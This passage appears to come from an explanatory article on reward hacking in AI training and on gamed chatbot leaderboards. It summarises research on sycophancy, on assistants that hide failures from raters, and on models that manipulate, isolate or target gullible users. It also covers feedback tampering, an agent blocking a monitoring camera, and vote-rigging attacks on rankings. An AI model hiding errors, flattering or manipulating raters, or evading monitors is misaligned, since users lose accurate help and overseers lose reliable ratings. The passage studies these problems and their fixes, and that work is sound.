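The thumbs-up button may not have been the only cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each of the changes may have played a part. It doesn't report training a version without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much that reward mattered.

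### How common is sycophancy now?

Researchers had documented sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human feedback made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a truthful one. They also found that five leading assistants would praise a text more when told the user had written it, and would drop a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?"

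Later measurements of sycophancy vary with how it is defined. SycEval, a 2025 test in mathematics and medicine, reported sycophancy in 58% of cases across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models. But that figure includes cases where a model changed a wrong answer to a right one after the user objected, which is often what a user would want. BrokenMath gives models plausible but false mathematical statements to prove, and the best model tested accepted them 29% of the time. That is better evidence of a fault, because no user benefits from a proof of something false.

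Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google said that its Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions. Both companies have since released newer models. The improvement is plausible because developers have had a strong reason to work on the problem since April 2025, but scores from different tests are hard to compare. In 2026, Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, who broadly agreed that sycophancy was serious but disagreed about which behaviors counted.

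Subtler forms of sycophancy probably remain. For example, the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often missed endorsements in GPT-5.6's replies to distressed people. A 2026 MIT study found that features that adapt an assistant to a user over many sessions can make this kind of social sycophancy worse.

The effect on users is less well established. In a randomized study from 2024, María Victoria Carro found that people trusted a sycophantic assistant less, even when they could check its answers. This suggests that flattery can backfire once people recognize it, though it may do more harm when they don't. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on an accountant with no history of mental illness who became delusional over a series of conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged his beliefs and told him to stop taking his medication. We can't tell from individual cases how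 often such harm occurs, or what would have happened without the chatbot.

### What the rater cannot see

People who are swayed by flattery could in principle recognize it, but the robot hand's raters could not see what they needed to know from the camera's view. AI systems now often search the web, run programs and edit files, and the person rating the result may see only a short summary.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a rater who sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest and compares two results by how good she expects each to be. The developer then trains the AI as if she had seen everything. Training therefore rewards whatever looks best to her, even if she reasons perfectly from what she can see and the developer collects unlimited comparisons.

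One example is an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user won't see them. Suppose the installation fails half the time. A working installation is worth 3 points to the user, a reported failure is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because she will lose an afternoon finding out what is wrong.

A successful installation prints nothing, so a blank screen could mean success or a hidden failure. Say a rater values success at 3 points, a hidden failure at −1 and an error message at 0. If she believes a blank screen means success 80% of the time, its expected value to her is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she prefers the blank screen to the error message with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)), or 90%. So when both installations have failed, she will usually choose the one that shows no error.

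| | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that reports failures | 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.1 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 |
| Assistant that hides failures | 2.2 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.0 |

Hiding failures doubles the assistant's average rating and reduces its true value by a third. Being more suspicious helps the rater less than one might expect. If she thinks a blank screen means success with probability q, she values it at 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, which is above 0 whenever q is more than a quarter. She could believe that 70% of blank screens hide a failure and still rate a blank screen above an honest error message.

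The rater's scores would be right on average if she knew which assistant she was rating and exactly how often it hid failures. She would then rate a blank screen 3 from the honest assistant and 1 from the other, and their average ratings would be 1.5 and 1.0. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and a rater who compares anonymous outputs can't know which assistant produced them.

"Deceptive inflation" is behavior that makes the rater overestimate results more than she would have otherwise. A related failure, "overjustification", means giving up some real value to make a good impression. Suppose the assistant follows each successful installation with a long log that proves it worked but wastes the user's time, reducing the installation's value from 3 points to 2.5. Its rating still rises from 2.2 to 2.5 because the rater no longer has any doubt that it worked.

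Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and the highest-rated behavior is not truly the best available, then it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best behavior. A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this, but in other cases different accounts of what raters want would fit their ratings equally well.

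### Would better raters solve the problem?

Much of the trouble comes from hurried raters and weak reward models rather than from approval itself. Wen's answer key for the reading task consists of judgments by people who had enough time, and Gao's larger reward models could withstand more optimization than the smaller ones. A company that spent more on raters' time and reward models would get better results.

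A better reward model predicts human ratings more accurately, but it doesn't correct the raters' mistakes. When hurried raters approve fluent wrong answers, a perfect reward model would predict that approval, and training on its predictions would lead the AI system to produce such answers more often.

Better raters remove some of the errors that training could exploit, but harder optimization can find the ones that remain. In the earlier example, 2% of wrong answers fooled the rater. If only 0.2% fooled a better rater, that rater would approve the chosen answer 12% of the time when the chatbot wrote 64 wrong answers, and 72% of the time when it wrote 640, which is almost the same as the first rater's rate with 64. Real training is less tidy and often finds correct answers too. Still, a company that measures how often its raters make mistakes on ordinary answers may greatly underestimate how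 often they will approve wrong answers that training has selected to please them.

Some failures occur even when raters are careful. The rater in the installation example reasons correctly from what she sees, and more time with a blank screen would not reveal the error. She needs to see the hidden messages, just as the robot hand's raters needed the white lines.

The users who tried the new GPT-4o were the people OpenAI wanted to please, rather than substitutes for them. They judged answers in their own conversations, and they seem to have liked the model. Testing it on more users would have shown OpenAI more precisely how much they liked it, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the model was good for them.

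## Can an AI pressure or change the people who rate it?

Training made the answers in Wen's experiment more misleading, but it didn't change the raters, who could presumably have judged another chatbot's answers as well as before. An AI system could also raise its ratings by changing its raters or influencing who rates it.

Suppose a novelist sends a chatbot one chapter a week and rates its comments with a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the chatbot claims to have checked the dates in a chapter when it hasn't, it misleads her about one output. It pressures or changes the novelist herself if it flatters her until she rates it more generously, argues with every complaint until she stops complaining, or threatens to tell her publisher that she uses AI. It could also persuade her that her writing group is jealous of her, so that she depends on the chatbot for advice.

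An AI can also raise its ratings by keeping only the users who are easily pleased. If half of a chatbot's users approve 40% of its answers and the other half approve 90%, its average approval rate is 65%. If it bores the more demanding half into leaving, the average rises to 90%, even though its answers haven't improved.

As with misleading answers, training can make such behavior more common without the AI system planning it.

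### Why later ratings matter

Suppose the novelist approves 60% of the chatbot's honest comments. If the chatbot uses its first session to turn her against her writing group, she finds this unsettling and approves only 20% of its comments that week. From then on she relies on the chatbot and approves 90% of its comments, regardless of their quality.

| Sessions that count towards the reward | Expected approvals for honest comments | Expected approvals for turning her against the group |
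|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.3 |

If the developer counts only the present session, the chatbot gets three times as much reward for honest comments as for influencing the novelist. If three or more sessions count, it gets more reward for influencing the novelist.

Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The chatbot then maximizes

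r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the present reward. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the present reward. In an endless series of sessions, the chatbot loses 0.4 now by influencing the novelist and gains 0.3 in every later session, so influencing her pays if 0.3γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 0.4. This is true whenever γ is above about 0.57.

A chatbot rewarded only for its present answer has less reason to put effort into changing its rater, though it may still have reason to flatter her if flattery raises the current rating.

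### Rigging what the system learns

The novelist's ratings may also determine what the chatbot tries to do next. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal from people while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to choose and adopts the answer. Her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking offers easier rewards.

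If the child knows this, she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose she loses 1 point by asking her mother. She still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point she would get by asking her father. Yet asking the mother wastes a point under either goal, because it leaves a banker with 9 points instead of 10 and a doctor with 0 instead of 1. The child gives up the point only to make sure that she gets the easier goal. A chatbot would do something similar if it went out of its way to collect feedback from users with low standards.

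Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behavior can change the goal it will learn on average. The process is unriggable if

E[R | π] is the same for every policy π,

where R is the reward function that the agent ends up with and π is its way of choosing actions. A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one only reveals what both of them think.

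An unriggable process can still reward an agent for replacing its intended goal with an easier one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent should then try to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. With or without the swap, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the average goal is the same and the process counts as unriggable. But the agent has a good reason to make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

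An agent may also avoid feedback. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a small grid, where the agent could collect money, collect a stethoscope or visit a parent first. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent treated the two goals as equally likely until it asked. With a 0.1-point penalty for moving, it estimated that going straight for the money was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. Asking and then fetching the stethoscope would have earned only 0.7. The agent learned not to ask, and it scored −0.1 on the goal that both parents would have given it.

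*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term feedback tampering for an agent's undesirable influence on how people train or update its reward function. In the paper's example, an agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly gives 1 point for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent passes the user, she reverses the two values. The agent can also reach switches that change them.

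Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the agent lets the user correct it, the most it can score at any moment is 1 point. If it avoids her and delivers the rocks, it scores 2, and if it also flips the diamond switch, it scores 3. An agent that maximizes its recorded reward will therefore avoid the user, flip the switch and deliver everything.

One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its present reward function instead of any it might have later. It then gains nothing by making its future scoring more generous. But if it expects that a correction would change its later actions, it has a reason to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that this reason disappears if the agent plans as though its goal will never change, provided that the reward function affects nothing else the agent cares about. The drawback is that such an agent can't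 prepare for a correction, even a predictable one.

Both papers also discuss having the agent pursue the goal that people would have given it if it had not interfered. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent instructed to maximize whatever reward someone will write on a note in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

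For the novelist, this would mean predicting how she would have rated the comments if she had never used the chatbot. Nobody can observe that rating, so nobody can check the prediction directly. The method could also ignore changes she would welcome. If she has learned from the chatbot to notice a weak plot, its influence has improved her standards.

Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may still have a reason to seek more information, perhaps by forcefully interrogating the user. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a serious drawback because developers want to be able to correct a system after releasing it.

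These results describe idealized agents, and the simulations use a few squares on a grid. They show what an agent could gain by influencing people, but not whether a chatbot would learn to do it.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, using other language models to play its users. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the conversations that users had rated especially well or badly. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

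| Setting | What the user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking | A ticket, though the booking tool failed out of the user's sight | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Help in deciding whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that the user was more likely to try it |
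| Politics | An answer to a question on a divisive subject | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful behavior a thumbs up. This is unrealistic for therapy, since many people would mark down a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs. In a second version, the researchers made only 2% of users gameable and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also did this when the backgrounds didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

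This kind of targeting is hard to detect. A company that read 100 random conversations would probably find at most two or three with a gameable user, and would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of finding none. The model that targeted the 2% scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice by citing the user's well-being, so reading the reasoning might falsely reassure a reviewer.

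The therapy conversations lasted only one turn, so the model had no later rating to gain by changing the user. It learned to recognize people who would already reward harmful advice. The advice setting comes closer to changing the rater, because the model's first message affected what the user did, which affected the user's later rating. But the researchers set up the simulation so that users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than one or two steps did. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much worse the problem gets when more future ratings count.

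Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. In one, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, where it made up as much as 75% of the total in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the fix had worked.

The other fix used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of it was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often failed to flag this. It was better at spotting open encouragement of drug use or extreme political views, but the model could still learn harmful behavior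 from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. A language model playing a gullible patient may be much easier to please than any real patient, and the researchers' instructions shaped what it rewarded. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of people would give such ratings. That seems right, but the simulation can't show how large that minority is or whether a model could identify those people from what they type. The harm also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to Llama, but this doesn't make the simulated users more realistic.

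Testing this on real people would be expensive, and it would be unethical to let a model encourage someone's drug use to see how that person rated it. Williams and colleagues cite Wen's experiment as evidence from real people in a less dangerous setting. But the models in that experiment had no information about individual raters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can single out vulnerable people or change how someone rates.

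### How persuasive are AI systems?

To change a rater's mind, an AI needs skill as well as a reason. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this skill in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

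In three of the experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, these conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

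| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the policy statements by vote, spent an average of eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 when the researchers compared debaters and AI within each experiment.

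The AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

People were very bad at noticing when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. A contractor with three minutes per answer could hardly check 37 claims either. A company could therefore limit how much and how fast an AI writes to its raters, though people in the experiment felt they learned less from slower, shorter messages.

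In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This is a reason to be cautious about ratings, because people rated the AI favourably for the same conversations that led them to give more.

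Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect ratings given as soon as a conversation ends, but it suggests that changing a rater's standards for long would probably take repeated contact, such as the novelist's weekly sessions.

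The study measures how well AI systems can persuade people about policies or a charity when researchers instruct them to. It doesn't show that the systems are equally persuasive about the quality of their own work, or that training leads them to try. In a UK test in August 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer, who was deciding whether to accept the code rather than rating the agent for training, refused.

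### Rewarding one step at a time

If later ratings give an AI a reason to change its rater, a developer can leave those ratings out of the reward, but a system that doesn't take the future into account may be useless at long tasks. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way around this, which he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

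The overseer can think ahead even if the agent doesn't. He would presumably disapprove of turning the novelist against her friends, so the agent wouldn't do it. The extra approval she might give later would not affect its choice. Christiano also expected mistakes in the design to do less damage. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will probably do mediocre work, but it has no reason to keep him apathetic.

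The drawback is that the agent's decisions are only as good as the overseer's ability to recognize a good action. An agent that found a brilliant chess move would not play it if the overseer would think it a blunder. The overseer may also approve a bad action because he doesn't understand it. A later forum post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains that the idea is appealing since such agents wouldn't lie to their overseers, because the overseers wouldn't want them to. The post also describes this as much less simple than it sounds, and expresses skepticism about the training methods Christiano proposed for building such agents.

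Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest sum of present and expected later rewards. MONA favors the action with the highest value of

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. In the novelist's case, r_I could be her approval in the first session, which is 0.6 for honest comments and 0.2 for turning her against the group. Suppose an overseer adds 0.3 for comments that will improve later chapters and subtracts 0.5 for isolating her. The totals are 0.9 and −0.3, so the chatbot learns to comment honestly. Her later approvals never enter the sum.

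Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In one, a language model earned reward for writing correct tests for a programming problem and then writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy, so it earned high reward even though its programs did badly on a separate set of tests. MONA produced lower recorded reward but better programs.

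In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and then based its decisions on the tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

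These two settings had only two steps each. The third was a longer task on a simple grid, where an agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. The camera was meant to end the task after one box. An agent that took enough later steps into account learned to block the camera and score twice, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes an agent's incentive to control later events and rewards, but not its incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current action. If the chatbot can convince the overseer that the writing group is bad for the novelist, it will still earn his approval for isolating her. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't cure sycophancy, since a single flattering answer can win approval. MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue long-term aims it picked up elsewhere in training.

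The overseer must also base his approval on what he expects rather than on what happens afterwards. When the researchers instead based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Waiting to see whether advice worked would help developers catch flattery, but rewarding a system for the results also rewards it for influencing those results and how people later judge them.

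MONA also makes an AI less likely to learn good ideas that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

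### Separating and rotating raters

A company can also make raters harder to influence by keeping them separate from users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Suppose 2% of people would reward encouragement to take drugs. If a randomly chosen rater judges each answer, such encouragement goes unrewarded 98% of the time, even when the user would have rewarded it. This protection weakens if raters chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, because their messages reveal something about them.

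Using separate raters costs money, whereas users rate for free. Separate raters also don't know what only the user knows, such as whether the comments helped the novelist finish her chapter, and giving a contractor her whole manuscript would intrude on her privacy. They can also miss subtle influence, as GPT-4o-mini did when it filtered the booking conversations. A reasonable compromise would be to use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations that need attention and let separate raters decide what to reward.

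Rotating raters limits how long an AI system can benefit from having influenced one of them. In the earlier table, turning the novelist against her group earned the chatbot more approvals than honest work only from the third session onwards. If a different paid rater took over after every two sessions, the chatbot would expect 1.2 approvals per rater from honest work and only 1.1 from influencing them. The company can't replace the novelist in this way, because nobody else is writing her book.

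Each new rater has to read enough of the novel to judge the comments. Suppose that takes an hour, and rating each session takes another ten minutes. One rater could cover ten sessions in 2 hours and 40 minutes, while five raters covering two sessions each would need 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. If the five relied on the chatbot's own summary of the novel to save time, the chatbot could influence all of them through it.

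Rotation also makes slow changes harder to see. A rater who had followed the novelist for ten weeks might notice that she no longer mentions her writing group, but one who started in week nine wouldn't know she ever had one.

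## How are public rankings and feedback buttons rigged?

Companies and outsiders also game ratings deliberately, and public rankings give them a reason to. ZDNet Korea reports that when Demis Hassabis of Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, he announced that it ranked first in every category on LMArena, as Arena was then called. A company that climbs the ranking gets free advertising, and the site profits from the attention too. The site began selling evaluations to businesses that September, and The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that investors have since valued it at $1.7 billion.

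### Entering many versions and keeping the best score

A company can climb a ranking without improving its model by testing several variants and publishing only the highest score. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300. The site estimates scores from a limited number of votes, so each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of, say, 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1,315, which is 15 points too high.

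| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Real variants differ in quality. If their true scores also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest measured score among ten variants would be about 22 points above the average variant's true score. Half of that lead would be luck and the rest a real advantage with voters.

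New votes gradually shrink the error caused by luck. If the winning score is based on 3,000 votes and the site collects another 3,000 after the release, the 15-point error falls to about 7.5 points. After 27,000 new votes, it falls to 1.5.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sets of records, covering two million comparisons and 243 models, to investigate how companies were using the site. They found that between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, the main ranking included 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs. The site published scores only for models that companies went on to release.

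The researchers then submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly attributes the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, and if those are the usual 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that is allowed to choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

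The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, saying in one place that ten variants add about 100 points and in another that twenty add about 50. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. That estimate fits the arithmetic above if each score has an error of about 5 points. An 11-point lead implies an expected win rate of less than 52%, but it could still move a model up several places where scores are close.

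LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should find a company's best model. It said companies couldn't simply report their highest test score, because LMArena published only the score of the released model. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out that this misses the main complaint, because a company can release whichever variant scored highest and keep the other scores secret.

Testing also gives companies data, because a company that runs its own model for the site receives the questions visitors ask that model. The more often its models appear, the more it learns about what voters want. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for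 Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It also said that open models had received 40.9% of comparisons, not the 8.8% it thought Singh and colleagues had claimed. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' estimate for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

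Singh and colleagues tested how useful the data were by training versions of a model on different amounts of them. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but practice on visitors' questions probably helps at least somewhat.

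Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, as the paper acknowledges, and LMArena was defending its main product.

### Llama 4 and the new rules

In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labeled the model experimental, but Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many people assumed it was the version Meta was releasing. When they tried the released version, they noticed it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

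LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version. The released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, which summarizes a report by Wiggers. Meta's head of generative AI called a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions "simply not true" (*If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying*, 2026).

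More votes would not have corrected this error, because people were voting on the experimental model rather than the one Meta released. As far as anyone has shown, the votes were genuine and people liked the experimental model.

LMArena has since changed its rules. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, it marks a score based on votes on an unreleased model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. By April 2026, it also required companies to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical. It removes a model from the ranking if the two turn out to differ, or if the company doesn't make the model public within two weeks of the score's release.

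These rules directly address the Llama 4 problem and reduce the benefit of a lucky score. But companies can still test variants under codenames, which Arena presents as a way for visitors to influence models before release. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants each company could test at a time, for example to three. Publishing every score would let readers see whether a company had entered one model or picked the best of 27.

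### Style control

Style control is Arena's attempt to separate what an answer says from how it looks. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for features such as length, headings, lists and bold type. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A − γx)),

where s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, x is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is how strongly length attracts votes. The site estimates γ from the votes themselves. If the longer answer wins more often than the two models' strengths would predict, the formula attributes the difference to length.

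Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B. Without the adjustment, A leads by 0.41, or about 70 points. If A's answers are usually longer, and the extra length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.41, A's adjusted lead is only about 18 points. The formula then predicts that A would win about 53% of votes if both answers were the same length.

When the site introduced the adjustment in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

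But style and substance are hard to separate. When an answer is longer because it contains something useful, the formula may attribute part of that benefit to length. And if the site doesn't count emojis or compliments, a company can still gain votes by adding them.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without gaming, a lead can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena and looked for the smallest set whose removal would change the winner. Removing two votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another. In those votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

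The researchers couldn't try every possible set of votes, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking exactly. Any change they report is therefore certain, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also have changed the ranking.

The result does not show that anyone cheated, because the researchers chose the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. The same method changed the top team in a dataset of 109,892 basketball games by removing 17 games.

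Removing a few votes can change the winner of a close race. Suppose A beats B by 5,010 votes to 4,990. Removing 21 of A's wins puts B ahead, but removing 21 votes at random would have only about a one in two million chance of doing so. If A had won by 6,000 to 4,000, we would have to remove 2,001 of its wins to put B ahead. Two votes can therefore decide first place between two nearly equal versions of GPT-4, but they could hardly lift a model from 45th place to first.

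The most robust ranking in the study was MT-bench, where experts compared six models' answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the winner, compared with less than 0.3% for every crowdsourced ranking they studied. They suggest that the expert raters and better questions made MT-bench more stable. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because when an AI model judged the answers instead, changing the winner still required removing 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%. Larger gaps between the six models may also have helped.

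Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, told The Decoder that the people who cast such influential votes may have misclicked or not been paying attention. Buyers should treat two models this close as tied, even though the company in first place will probably still advertise its rank.

### How many votes would it take to cheat?

False votes can also change the order of closely ranked models. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because an attacker who can recognize a model from its answers can vote for it every time. Arena's founders Stoica and Angelopoulos, with researchers at Google and several universities, studied this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They could identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy, and they used past votes to simulate an attack.

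| Goal in the simulation | False votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the second-placed model to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Raise the fifth-placed model to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Raise the model in 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more conversations than votes because the site chooses which models to compare, and the target model appears in only a small share of comparisons. Models with few votes were generally easier to move in the rankings than models with many.

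Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. The ranking formula estimates all the models' strengths together, so a false vote between two other models can also affect the target's position. In an idealized simulation, 20,000 votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker tried to influence only comparisons that included the target. According to the abstract, "hundreds" of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but that must refer to a gain of fewer than ten places. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and conditions closer to real ones, the more efficient attack gained five places on average and the target-only attack gained three. The more efficient attack also worked on a version of the ranking that adjusts for length.

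Both groups tested defenses, which mostly make cheating more expensive rather than impossible. The first study estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without defenses. Requiring logins and limiting votes per account would force an attacker to obtain many accounts. Refusing repeated questions would add about $2.20 per conversation, so raising the fifth-placed model to first would cost roughly $450,000. But a company that can easily recognize its own model's answers might avoid most of that expense.

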